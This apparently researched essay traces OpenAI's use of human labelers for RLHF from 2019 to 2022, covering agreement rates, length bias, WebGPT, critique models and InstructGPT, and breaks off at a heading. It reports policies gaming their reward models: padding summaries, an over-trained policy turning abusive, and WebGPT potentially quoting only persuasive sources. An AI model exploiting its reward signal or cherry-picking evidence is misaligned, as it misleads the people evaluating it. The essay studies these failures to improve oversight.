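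The labelers who judged summaries seem to have shared a standard that differed from the authors'. This fits with their using a shortcut, but copying can't fully explain it, because all 100 items came from the original GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries whole from the post. The paper has no comparable figures for the trained model's summaries, where the shortcut would have mattered most.

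Low agreement also made bad labelers hard to find. A freelancer who disagreed with the answer key might be careless, or might have judged differently whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. Even Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with each other on almost four items in ten. They suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both are real.

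### The reversed sign

One night, a bug in a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy got the highest reward for the writing that labelers liked least. A mistake like this would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps a policy close to the original model. As a result, GPT-2 still wrote natural English while the training pushed it toward the worst possible rating.

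The instructions for happy continuations told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly workers pull to stop the production line. Any labeler could then have halted the run. This would help only with online collection, because nobody reads the policy's new output during an offline run. It would also have required a new channel between labelers and researchers, since Scale's interface returned only the number of the chosen text.

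### Irving and Askell on studying the judges

Seven months before the GPT-2 results, one of their authors, Geoffrey Irving, and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that machine learning researchers needed help with this side of the work. They pointed out that an AI system trained on people's answers can go wrong because the people answer badly, however well the algorithm works. People rely on snap judgments, lack knowledge and have biases. Their answers can also depend on wording. In a companion post of the same name, which announced OpenAI's plans to hire social scientists full time, Irving and Askell noted that people may judge an action's wrongness differently if the question contains the word "morally".

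Irving and Askell wanted experiments on whether tests can identify good judges, whether training improves them, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", encouraged by research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions one to two years later.

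They saw an advantage over most social science, which tries to describe people as they are. A laboratory only needs good answers, so it can train its judges and drop those who still do poorly, as long as the selection doesn't introduce its own bias. But researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether a selection test works, and the answers in Scale's benchmarks were based only on agreement among trusted labelers.

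Most of Irving and Askell's proposals concern debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one is telling the truth. Language models could not yet debate well enough to test this, so they proposed using human debaters, one of whom would lie. They worried that such experiments might make debate look safer than it is, because people may be worse liars than a trained AI system.

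They had already tried a few informal debates. In one, about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and the judge and the people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but letting the judge ask questions was easy. The GPT-2 researchers received only numbers from Scale and had no such exchange with the labelers.

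## 2020: OpenAI hires and trains its own team for summaries

A year after the GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI returned to summaries, and this time its researchers did most of the work they had previously left to Scale. Stiennon and colleagues found labelers through Upwork, Scale and another vendor, Lionbridge, but did the training and testing themselves, on a website they had built for the purpose. According to OpenAI's post on the project, the team had about 80 contractors. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many summaries they judged.

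To avoid a repeat of 2019, when labelers had rewarded copying, the researchers switched from online to batched label collection and stayed in close contact with the labelers. They also used larger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The GPT-2 model used in 2019 had 774 million, so the increase in size could also have contributed to better results.

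The posts again came from Reddit, and about two thirds were about relationships. The researchers kept only posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models' summaries also had to stay within 48 tokens.

### Training a labeler

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions began with a table of Reddit slang and listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: it should capture the essence of the post, be clear, be accurate, serve the same purpose as the post, be concise, and match the post's style. The researchers set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and told labelers they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

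New recruits went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. These explanations could help poor labelers improve, whereas Scale's hidden tests in 2019 had served mainly to catch them. Recruits stayed if they met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, though Stiennon and colleagues don't give either threshold or say how many people failed.

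### Reading the summary before the post

Before seeing the post, a labeler read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". Someone who has just read a post fills the gaps in a bad summary without noticing, so writing the interpretation first revealed ambiguities the labeler might otherwise have missed. It probably also discouraged the 2019 shortcut of looking for copied sentences, since the labeler couldn't see the post yet.

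One example in the released data concerns a car accident in the Netherlands. The model's summary mentioned "2-3m damage to my car", although the post said that the crash had pushed the car two to three meters. The labeler's note on this summary was "Was the accident caused by driving fast", and the note on the summary by the post's author was "Unclear what happened." The labeler then read the post and chose the author's version. Stiennon and colleagues warn that labelers may have edited such notes afterwards, so the notes may not reflect their first impressions.

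Labelers compared each pair of summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The website also let them explain a choice or object to a question.

This work was slow. The training data's roughly 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours", an average of nearly two minutes or more each. Contractors on the 2017 games had needed three to five seconds per comparison.

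### Supervision after hiring

Other labelers also answered between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions. The researchers used agreement on these questions as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers sometimes answered questions themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask for clarification and discuss hard comparisons with one another in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasional one-on-one video calls about disagreements. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

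Collecting labels in batches gave the team time for this. The paper's appendix lists four successive training sets for the reward model, of about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and almost 65,000 comparisons. In 2019, by contrast, the team had retrained the reward model 19 times in a single run.

Over a long project, the group's standards may shift as labelers gain experience and new people join, which Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. To check for this, they included in most batches some pairs comparing a summary from the supervised model, which had learned only from human-written summaries, with the one by the post's author. If labelers began choosing one kind more often than before, their standards had probably shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

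This check takes little work, but it can miss a lot. One of the supervised models had 438 such pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a shift of a point or two would be too small to detect. Two changes with opposite effects, such as growing stricter about both accuracy and style, could also cancel out.

### How often people agreed

| Who | Which comparisons | Agreement |
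|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Pairs from the same model | 73% ± 4% |
| Two researchers, after discussion | Cases they had talked over | About 95% |
| Labeler and researcher | All training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3% |
| Two labelers | All training data | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Main evaluation of the models | 73% ± 3% |
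| Two labelers | Main evaluation of the models | 73% ± 2% |

The 77% figure covers only one kind of pair, which Stiennon and colleagues chose because they had labeled more pairs of that kind themselves than of any other. 73% better represents the training data as a whole. Rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

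The gap between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so it does not show that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Labelers judging the same kind of pair agreed with one another only 69% of the time. Two groups would not usually agree more with each other than either group does internally, which suggests that chance slightly raised the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers.

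Even so, the change from 2019 is large. Ziegler and colleagues had offered four options instead of two, so the raw rates aren't comparable, but correcting for chance puts them on a common scale. Agreement between two researchers on Reddit summaries barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, which suggests the two tasks were about equally hard. Agreement between a researcher and a labeler rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or to 0.46 if we use the figure for all the training data.

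The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion suggests that most of their disagreements could be resolved, because someone had overlooked something or someone gave way, and were not fixed differences of taste. The labelers' chat room may have had the same effect, but it also made their agreement rate a weaker check on their work, because people who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently.

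Some pairs of summaries had no obvious winner. In one post, a bride-to-be with no mother in her life dreaded shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law and was struggling to organize her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly described her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy, which favors the first summary, but didn't specify by how much.

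### Three votes or one

The researchers tested whether the combined judgment of several labelers matched the researchers' own more closely than a single labeler's did. The earlier error model, in which each person's accuracy is p ≈ 0.83 and mistakes are independent, predicts the result in two steps.

A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.58 + 0.35 ≈ 0.92

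A researcher who is also right 83% of the time matches that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between the panel and the researcher, against 72% for one labeler. Further votes would add less and less. By the same arithmetic, five votes would bring agreement to 81%, and even an infallible panel would reach only 83%, because the researcher would still be wrong one time in six.

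OpenAI nevertheless bought one label for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible. For the same money, it could have labeled 60,000 pairs with 83% accuracy or 20,000 pairs with 92% accuracy. In the team's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Tripling the number should therefore add about 1.7 points, and the more accurate labels would have had to add more than that to be worth buying.

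The reward model also averages labels to some extent, because it has to fit a single scoring rule to tens of thousands of separate choices. On pairs from the smaller supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, the same as an individual labeler, even though it had learned mostly from single, noisy labels.

Research on other kinds of data supports collecting one label per comparison, within limits. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, labeling many examples once works better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly, if the labelers' quality is above a threshold. In simulations with robot navigation data, *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabeling became vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. The summary labelers' implied error rate was 17%, which is close to that threshold, though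 the threshold may not apply to summaries. One label per comparison has remained common, and *ResponseRank* (2025) treats it as typical of RLHF.

### Why weaker labels were worth keeping

The researchers also tried throwing some labels away, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than having none. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

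This makes sense if the weaker labelers were still right more often than not, because their labels would then improve the reward model on average, and deleting them would lose information. But the team had already screened its recruits and dismissed the worst performers, so the experiment shows only that a second round of filtering was unnecessary, not whether the first round was needed.

Filtering by agreement also removes the pairs that labelers find hardest to judge. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied pairs from OpenAI's data that several people had judged. Labelers split 11 to 11 on one pair and agreed 22 to 0 on another. The researchers trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture, and a random sample. The mixture produced the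 most accurate reward model and the lowest-agreement set the least accurate. Their explanation is that people agree unanimously when one summary is plainly bad, and a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality. The sets were small, and the random sample was similar in makeup to the mixture, but the low-agreement pairs consistently gave poor results.

Later work at a much larger scale had a different result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved performance, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Those pairs did not come from a team that a laboratory had tested and coached, which may be why sorting them helped more.

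### Better than the posters' own summaries

In the main test, labelers compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, versus 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 70% of the time.

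Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The larger feedback-trained model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the posters' own summaries. It scored higher than the supervised models on every measure, with the largest gain in coverage.

nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the people who judged the models were apparently the people who had trained them. If you train a model on what some people like, those people will like the result, and it would be alarming if they didn't. Close work with annotators was not a discovery either, in nostalgebraist's view. Other researchers knew its value and used Mechanical Turk because they lacked the time or money for anything better.

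The first objection is fair, though the agreement figures partly offset it. During the main evaluation, labelers matched the researchers 73% of the time, so the researchers would presumably have ranked the models similarly. But the researchers had trained the labelers to share their judgment, and nobody outside the project had a say. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training system from scratch and again found that quality rose with model size. This supports the method but doesn't establish what other readers would have thought of OpenAI's summaries.

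### Copied sentences, a second time

The researchers also had labelers rate summaries from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the 2019 project had also used. Labelers again preferred the article's first three sentences, which averaged 6.23 out of 7, to the human-written summary, which averaged 5.54.

This time the researchers could investigate. In a sample of 143 cases, they found 20 in which labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. They read the labelers' explanations and largely agreed with them. In 13 of the 20 cases the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the "summaries" were highlights from the news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The labelers had only the article, so the extra facts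 looked invented to them.

The copied text was also about 50% longer. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, its score fell to 5.68, still slightly ahead. So the 2019 labelers' choice of copied news sentences may have been more reasonable than it seemed, although the 20 cases were the most extreme in the sample and are weak evidence about typical articles.

### The pull toward longer summaries

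Length complicated the Reddit results as well, because the trained models wrote summaries close to the limit. To estimate how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted labelers' choices from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the larger model's win rate dropped from 70% to 65%. The extra length had therefore multiplied the model's odds of winning by roughly 1.26, from about 1.9:1 to 2.3:1.

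The labelers' preference for longer summaries fit their instructions, which put conciseness fifth out of six criteria. The researchers had a similar preference. When both summaries came from the smaller supervised model, researchers chose the longer one 56% of the time and labelers 54%.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. On pairs from the feedback-trained model, labelers chose the longer summary 56% of the time, and the larger reward model chose it 60% of the time. Another test used summaries that labelers had edited to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, other labelers and the reward model both chose the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, labelers still chose it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% of the time according to the main text, or 66% according to the appendix. Small differences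 like these matter because the reward model's preference for length raises the policy's reward for longer summaries every time it writes one.

Later research found the same pattern in chatbots. People usually have only a slight preference for long answers. In comparisons of chatbot replies released by Anthropic, the replies people chose were on average only a little longer than those they rejected, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the bias "consistent but modest". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew toward length in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a group of surface features that includes verbosity had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

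Engineers have two simple remedies for length bias. They can balance the training data so that the longer answer doesn't win too often, or penalize length while fitting the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does both. But people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which balancing the data, or separating length from quality inside the reward model, lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where length mattered. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model still favored longer answers, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and penalized them.

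### Pushing the reward model too far

The policy exploited its reward model mildly through summary length, and severely in the experiment described earlier, in which the researchers weakened the penalty for straying from the original model. In that experiment, summary quality peaked when the predicted score was about as high as that of the top 1% of human-written summaries, and fell as the predicted score rose further.

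The over-trained policy summarized a Reddit post in which a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and became abusive. nostalgebraist noticed that the published examples kept ending with the same rude phrase, as if the reward model had learned to score it highly.

In a similar test, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, either by the reward model or by ROUGE, the word-matching formula. Quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

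With batched collection, the policy could drift in this way because no labeler saw its new summaries until the next batch. In the 2017 experiments, collecting all the labels for Pong at the start had led to endless rallies, and nostalgebraist wondered why a fixed reward model worked for summaries. A commenter suggested that the penalty made the difference, since the 2017 system apparently had none, and the gymnastics summary fits that explanation.

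### Whose preferences these were

Stiennon and colleagues surveyed their labelers anonymously and promised that the answers would not affect anyone's job. Twenty-one replied, about a quarter of the team. Thirteen were women and eight men. Among those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with the rest from Britain, India, Serbia, South Africa and Turkey. Two thirds were under 40, none was over 59, and about 85% had a university degree.

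Some labelers did far more work than others, so a head count is a poor guide to influence on the model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used the five busiest labelers in the released data, each of whom had supplied at least 5,373 training comparisons. Their total of at least 26,865 is equal to about two fifths of the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI describes, although the release also includes later batches meant mainly for evaluation. In the part of the data that *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used, ten labelers made 61% of the top forty's training comparisons. The survey doesn't show whether the busiest labelers were among the 21 who replied.

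The researchers accepted their own judgment as the standard for summaries. They thought this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended that laboratories hire labelers from the groups the technology affects and involve them in defining good behavior.

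## 2021 to 2022: OpenAI labelers on books, web research and critiques

In 2020 a labeler could check a summary in a few minutes, because the Reddit post behind it was short and the website displayed it. The work in OpenAI's next three projects was harder to check. A novel takes many hours to read, an answer about history or physics may need an expert to check, and a busy reader can miss errors when the article is long. The researchers chose such tasks partly because they expected future models to produce work that nobody could evaluate without help. In each project, a model did part of the checking for the labeler, so the quality of the labels also depended on how well the model helped.

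### A novel in two hundred pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each one. The software then joined 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into a new text for the model to summarize, and repeated this until a single summary of the book remained, which usually took four rounds.

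Labelers worked on one piece at a time, either writing a summary as a demonstration or comparing summaries the model had written. Many of them had worked on the Reddit summaries, and the researchers kept the earlier project's hourly pay, careful onboarding and regular contact. The researchers often had a second labeler comment in detail on a finished task and let the first one reply.

The researchers also tried to prevent the drift toward long summaries. They told labelers to choose the summary that made better use of its length. In this project, length had no significant effect on how good a summary seemed.

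Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a section and another 4 minutes to summarize it. They usually compared three summaries of the same section in pairs, which spread the reading time across the comparisons, so each comparison took only 1.8 minutes. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues estimated that the labor spent on 100,000 of their short tasks would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

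The drawback was that labelers compared a summary only with the text the model was summarizing. Above the first level, that text was a set of summaries, usually written by a model, and a mistake in it looked like a fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same passage might well have accepted this, and a labeler one level up had no way to catch it.

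Omissions add up in the same way. If an important fact had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have a 66% chance of surviving all four. Wu and colleagues liked the idea of letting labelers consult the original text, but doing so would have made the labelers' task harder, and their models could not process enough text at once.

### Forty books, read in full

For the final test, the researchers assigned two labelers to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. OpenAI reimbursed them for the books. Each reader wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other reader's on a scale from 1 to 7. This took each reader 13 hours per book, or more than 1,000 hours in total.

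The two readers agreed on which model summary was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for the Reddit summaries. Easier choices may explain some of the gap, since the models in this test differed greatly in size and training.

The best model's summaries were usually much worse than the readers' own. Just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. Whole books also got lower ratings than any of the separate steps, as one would expect if mistakes accumulated. Readers reported problems that labelers on the short tasks could easily have missed. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, and a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the later story.

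More labels on the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on every level. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the result, but they suggested noisy labels as one possible cause, because labelers agreed less often when the summaries they were working from were incoherent.

A recent experiment suggests that splitting up a task helps only with some kinds of questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model break hard questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, although that figure comes from at most 30 questions. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether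 the speaker was deceiving anyone.

### A web browser for a language model

WebGPT, released in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) took most of their questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

The model received each web page as plain text and responded with a command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase, or quote a passage. The software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and site. After at most 100 commands, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer using only the question and its saved quotes, with numbers showing which quote supported which claim. The researchers blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy other people's answers.

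GPT-3 could not use these commands, so contractors demonstrated them. They answered about 6,200 questions in a version of the browser with ordinary buttons, which gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers.

### Judging support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues thought it would be too difficult and subjective for contractors to research every claim themselves. They asked instead whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. (DeepMind's GopherCite, which also quoted evidence for its answers, followed in 2022.) The full procedure for a comparison was:

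1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its quotes, and rate how trustworthy each source is.
3. Mark how well supported each claim is and whether it is relevant to the question.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the two answers on unsupported claims, useful information and coherence.
6. Choose the more useful answer overall, or call it a tie.

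For example, one answer explained why some words are considered bad. It cited a Vermont Public Radio page for the claim that such words often concern bathroom functions or insult people's religion or skin color. A labeler could check this without knowing any linguistics, by reading the extract and deciding whether the station was a reliable source.

The instructions ranked unsupported information as most important, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. But for most of the project, the software required the full procedure on only 10% of comparisons. On the other comparisons, contractors could skip everything except the overall choice, which was the only part the researchers used for training. It is therefore unclear how many labels came from checking each claim.

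### Fifty-six contractors

The researchers first hired freelancers from Upwork, then used Surge AI, a labeling vendor, to collect data faster. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI supplied the rest. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Applicants watched a video, read detailed instructions and did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their trial work by hand.

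Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the reward model learned their preferences more than anyone else's. Demonstrations took about 15 minutes and comparisons about 10, which puts the whole dataset at roughly 5,100 hours of work. If those five worked at the average pace, each put in about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work.

To check quality, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. With 100 items, one labeler's agreement rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the check could identify a poor labeler but not rank the good ones.

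Nakano and colleagues counted it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other did not. Under that rule, two people choosing at random would agree only slightly more than half the time, or 52% if each called a tie on one pair in five. Agreement corrected for chance was therefore about the same as for the Reddit summaries, even though each comparison took several times as long and covered much less familiar material.

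The quoted references may partly explain why labelers agreed as often as they did. Nakano and colleagues argue that people agree more readily on whether a source supports a claim than on whether the claim is true, but they report no agreement rate for answers without references to compare against.

They also surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks about the shortcuts they had found. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers had to infer from the labels that people were rewarding copied sentences.

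### Preferred answers and persuasive sources

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Labelers preferred that answer 56% of the time over one that a contractor wrote using the same browser.

In a second test, the researchers removed the references from the model's answers and compared them with the top-voted replies on Reddit. They hired held-out labelers, new contractors who had produced none of the model's training data and had not seen the detailed instructions. These labelers preferred the model's answer 69% of the time. This partly addresses nostalgebraist's objection to the 2020 results, that a model trained to please certain people will naturally please them.

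Nakano and colleagues nonetheless considered the first test more meaningful. Without references, the new contractors had to check facts with a search engine, which is hard to do well. The model and Reddit users also wrote in different styles, so their answers were easy to tell apart, and many Reddit replies showed little effort.

Both tests measured preference. The researchers measured accuracy separately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than GPT-3's but less often than people's. One false answer, that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", drew on an unreliable website. Labelers were supposed to mark such sources down, but the researchers suspected that the training questions had seldom led the model to sites like this.

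The WebGPT paper expressed more concern about what further training would encourage. The reward model scored each answer together with its quotes, so the policy could get a higher score by choosing quotes that labelers would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. Labelers saw only the pages the model had chosen. If nine reliable pages contradicted a claim and one supported it, the model could quote only that one, and the claim would count as supported.

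Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in the debates that Irving and Askell had proposed studying. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, even when it is wrong.

### Labelers as critics

In the third project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to find fault with answers. They used contractors whom OpenAI had hired and paid by the hour. The paper's acknowledgments name 19 labelers, at least 17 of whom are also named in the book project's acknowledgments. By then, some of the labelers had been judging summaries for OpenAI for a year or more.

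Labelers read a short story or an article, wrote questions that asked for a summary of one aspect of it, and answered them. They then wrote critiques of a model's answers. For example, when a model described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, a labeler pointed out that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. Labelers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the last. They also rewrote answers to fix the flaws and marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful. The training data for this task included about 15,000 critiques by labelers and 42,000 of these helpfulness judgments.

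To test whether the model's critiques helped people, the researchers had labelers write some deliberately misleading answers. Each contained a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and the labeler recorded what it was. The researchers therefore knew that these answers contained a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from an agreement rate.

Other labelers then looked for flaws in misleading answers, honest answers and model-written answers. The passages were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

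| | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the answer's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first two rows concern the misleading answers. The difference in the number of planted flaws found is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but even with help, labelers missed more than half of them. Overall, labelers with help wrote about 50% more critiques. The share of valid critiques held steady, which suggests that labelers weren't accepting whatever the model suggested. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor problems, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

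The last two rows matter for training. Without help, labelers found nothing wrong with almost half of the model's answers, and many of those answers probably had flaws. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to reward answers whose flaws are hard to see.

However, reward models usually learn from comparisons, and critiques made little difference to those. Saunders and colleagues had first tried showing critiques to people who were comparing two answers. The standard was the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's produced a small one that could have been chance.

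They also tried adding supporting quotes to the critiques. The quotes saved labelers a little under a minute per task but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting phrases that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. Quotes may matter less here than for WebGPT because the labelers already had the whole passage.

### When the assistant is wrong

OpenAI repeated the critique experiment with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, much as the 2022 labelers had planted flaws in summaries. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per review.

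A critic model called CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than these contractors did. Contractors who used its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They mainly helped by removing some of the bugs it had invented. The 2022 model's critiques had been much less helpful than those written by people.

Assistance can also make people worse at a task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people recruited online to check sentences written by an AI system. An AI assistant had researched each sentence, and the researchers varied how much of its work people saw. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

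When people saw only the search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64%, about the same as the 62% without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% where the assistant was right but significantly lowered it where the assistant was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

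This supports the decision to give WebGPT's labelers quotes and let them reach their own verdict. But Jain and colleagues trained their assistant to check other models' claims, so its training didn't favor a particular answer. WebGPT chose the evidence for its own answers and received a higher reward when labelers liked them, so the study doesn't address the worry about persuasive citations.

Xu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the assistant when they showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5 points on questions it got wrong. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by noticing bad ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes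 that it is hard to help judges who can already see the output of an AI system that is usually right.

The 2022 critiques probably fall somewhere between evidence and a verdict. A labeler can check a critique such as "the setting is a video game" against the passage, but the critique also directs the labeler's attention to the flaws the model has detected. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their model could detect flaws it did not describe in its critiques. Its yes-or-no judgments of whether an answer had flaws were more accurate at distinguishing honest answers from misleading ones than judgments based on its best critique.

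Practice may also change how much help people need. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people once those people had more experience, and found that accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83% across the full set of sentences. On the 280 difficult sentences, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. OpenAI's busiest labelers had hundreds of hours of practice, so experiments with newcomers may overstate how much such help would have improved their judgments.

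## 2021 to 2022: the forty labelers behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers chose the labelers' material for the book, web and critique projects. For InstructGPT, much of it came from OpenAI's customers, who might ask for a Facebook ad, a reply to an email or rap lyrics based on a news article. GPT-3 handled such requests badly because it had learned only to continue text. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests.

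*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. The contractors came from Upwork and Scale AI. They were a separate group from the workers in Kenya who labeled toxic text for OpenAI through another vendor. The researchers kept the team small so they could talk with the labelers often, and again used formal onboarding and a shared chat room. The acknowledgments name 39 labelers, one of them twice.

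The labelers' choices reached the public in January 2022, when the InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software send text to a model and receive its reply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

### The screening test

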